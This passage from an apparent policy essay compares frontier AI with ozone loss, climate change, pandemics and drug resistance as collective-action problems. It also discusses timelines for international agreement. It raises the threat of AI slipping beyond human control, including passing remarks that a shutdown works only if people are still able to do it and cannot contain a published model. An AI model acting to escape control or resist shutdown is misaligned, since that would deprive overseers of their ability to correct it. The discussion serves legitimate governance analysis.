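| | Ozone loss | Climate change | Drug-resistant infections | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of recognition | Fast | Slow | Very slow | Slow until 2022, then fast |
| Visibility of harm | Low at first, then easy to measure | Growing and measurable | Often hidden in medical records | Some incidents visible; the worst harm has not happened |
| Scientific agreement | Good on the cause by the late 1980s | Strong | Strong | Weak on loss of control |
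| Concentration of producers | High, in a few chemical companies | Low | Low, with millions of prescribers and farmers | High, in a few AI companies and chipmakers |
| Cost of restraint | Low | High but falling | Low per patient, higher for farms | Possibly very high, mostly in benefits forgone |
| Substitutes | Available within years | Poor at first, now good for electricity and cars | Few | Partial |
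| Military value | Slight | Indirect, since armies run on fuel | Slight | High |

AI most resembles ozone loss in that only a few companies produce the danger. But AI has none of the advantages that made the ozone treaty cheap, and it has far more military value than the products behind the other three problems. A country that gave up advanced AI before its rivals might therefore put its security at risk, whereas giving up CFCs early cost a country only a little money.

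On Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's two measures, the United States currently looks like a dragger, since its leaders see little danger of losing control of AI and think they would lose a lot by holding back. China may be closer to an intermediate, because it takes the danger more seriously in its official texts. Countries without an AI industry could demand strict rules while giving up little themselves. They are much like the small island states in the climate talks, whose emissions are too small for their restraint to matter. The ozone treaty, by contrast, had a pusher that also made a large share of the world's CFCs.

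The theory may also explain less here, because Sprinz and Vaahtoranta say their classification works less well when countries hardly differ in vulnerability or cost. If a system beyond human control could kill everyone, all countries are about equally vulnerable, so only differences in their beliefs and costs can explain why they disagree.

Trade sanctions would be technically possible because so few companies make advanced chips. However, the United States already withholds many of these chips from China for military reasons. Barrett's kind of sanction works only if a country that joins the agreement gets the trade back, so Washington would have to be willing to let China buy these chips if it joined.

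### Slow cause, sudden harm

There is a good case for calling AI a creeping crisis, because people are gradually coming to depend on it and the incidents of 2026 look like the early signs in Boin and colleagues' definition. The companies involved attributed several of these incidents to faults in particular tests and fixed those faults. That response may have been right in each case but still left the underlying problem unaddressed.

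The case against comparing AI with these problems is that its harms could follow their cause much sooner. CFCs take years to reach the upper atmosphere and can stay there for a century, and carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet long after a car has burned its fuel. An AI system could do its worst damage on the day somebody switches it on. This difference also makes late intervention more feasible for AI. Switching off a data centre removes a danger at once, if people are still able to do it, whereas nobody can quickly remove CFCs from the atmosphere. However, a shutdown would not contain a model that its developer has already published for anyone to copy.

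Both arguments are sound, because a catastrophe that takes only days can have causes that build up over years. Pandemics are similar. Boin and colleagues count COVID-19 as a creeping crisis because it spread while governments looked on, although hospitals in any one city filled within weeks.

If states responded to AI at the pace they responded to ozone loss, with the Bletchley summit of 2023 corresponding to 1974, they would agree on limits in 2036. At the pace of their response to climate change, from 1979 to the Paris Agreement, they would agree in 2059. Second Thoughts advised people worried about AI to "play the long game", because the serious risks were still some way off. That was reasonable advice in spring 2023, and building organisations and political contacts is useful on any timetable. But anyone who repeats the advice now has to explain how much time is left before those risks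 arrive.

### Which comparisons fail

Ozone loss is the most hopeful precedent but probably the most misleading. Manufacturers could change the gas in refrigerators because buyers did not care which gas kept their food cold. But buyers want AI for its ability to do difficult work, which also makes it dangerous. Narrower systems, such as those that predict protein shapes, can replace general ones for some purposes. Second Thoughts argues that safe AI is unlikely ever to beat unsafe AI on price the way solar power now often beats coal. This may be too pessimistic, since businesses also dislike software they cannot control, but a system can be reliable enough to sell and still be unsafe in rare cases with very serious consequences.

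AI resembles climate change more in its politics than in the nature of the threat. Both are collective-action problems, but there is no agreed unit for measuring the danger from AI as there is for carbon dioxide, a tonne of which is the same everywhere. Second Thoughts points out that stopping climate change means spending trillions of dollars to rebuild much of the economy, and calls the cost of AI safety measures trivial in comparison. That is true of tests and safeguards, but not of a long halt to AI development, which would mean giving up the benefits of AI.

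Pandemics are similar to AI in their timing, but the incentives differ because hardly anyone profits from a virus. Governments therefore argued about how to share protection, rather than whether to stop creating the threat.

Of the three problems, drug resistance seems the least similar to AI, because so many people cause it. The two would be more alike if AI became cheap enough for thousands of organisations to build the most capable systems. Governments would then have to change the behaviour of all those organisations, and after 80 years they have not managed to do the same with everyone who uses antibiotics.
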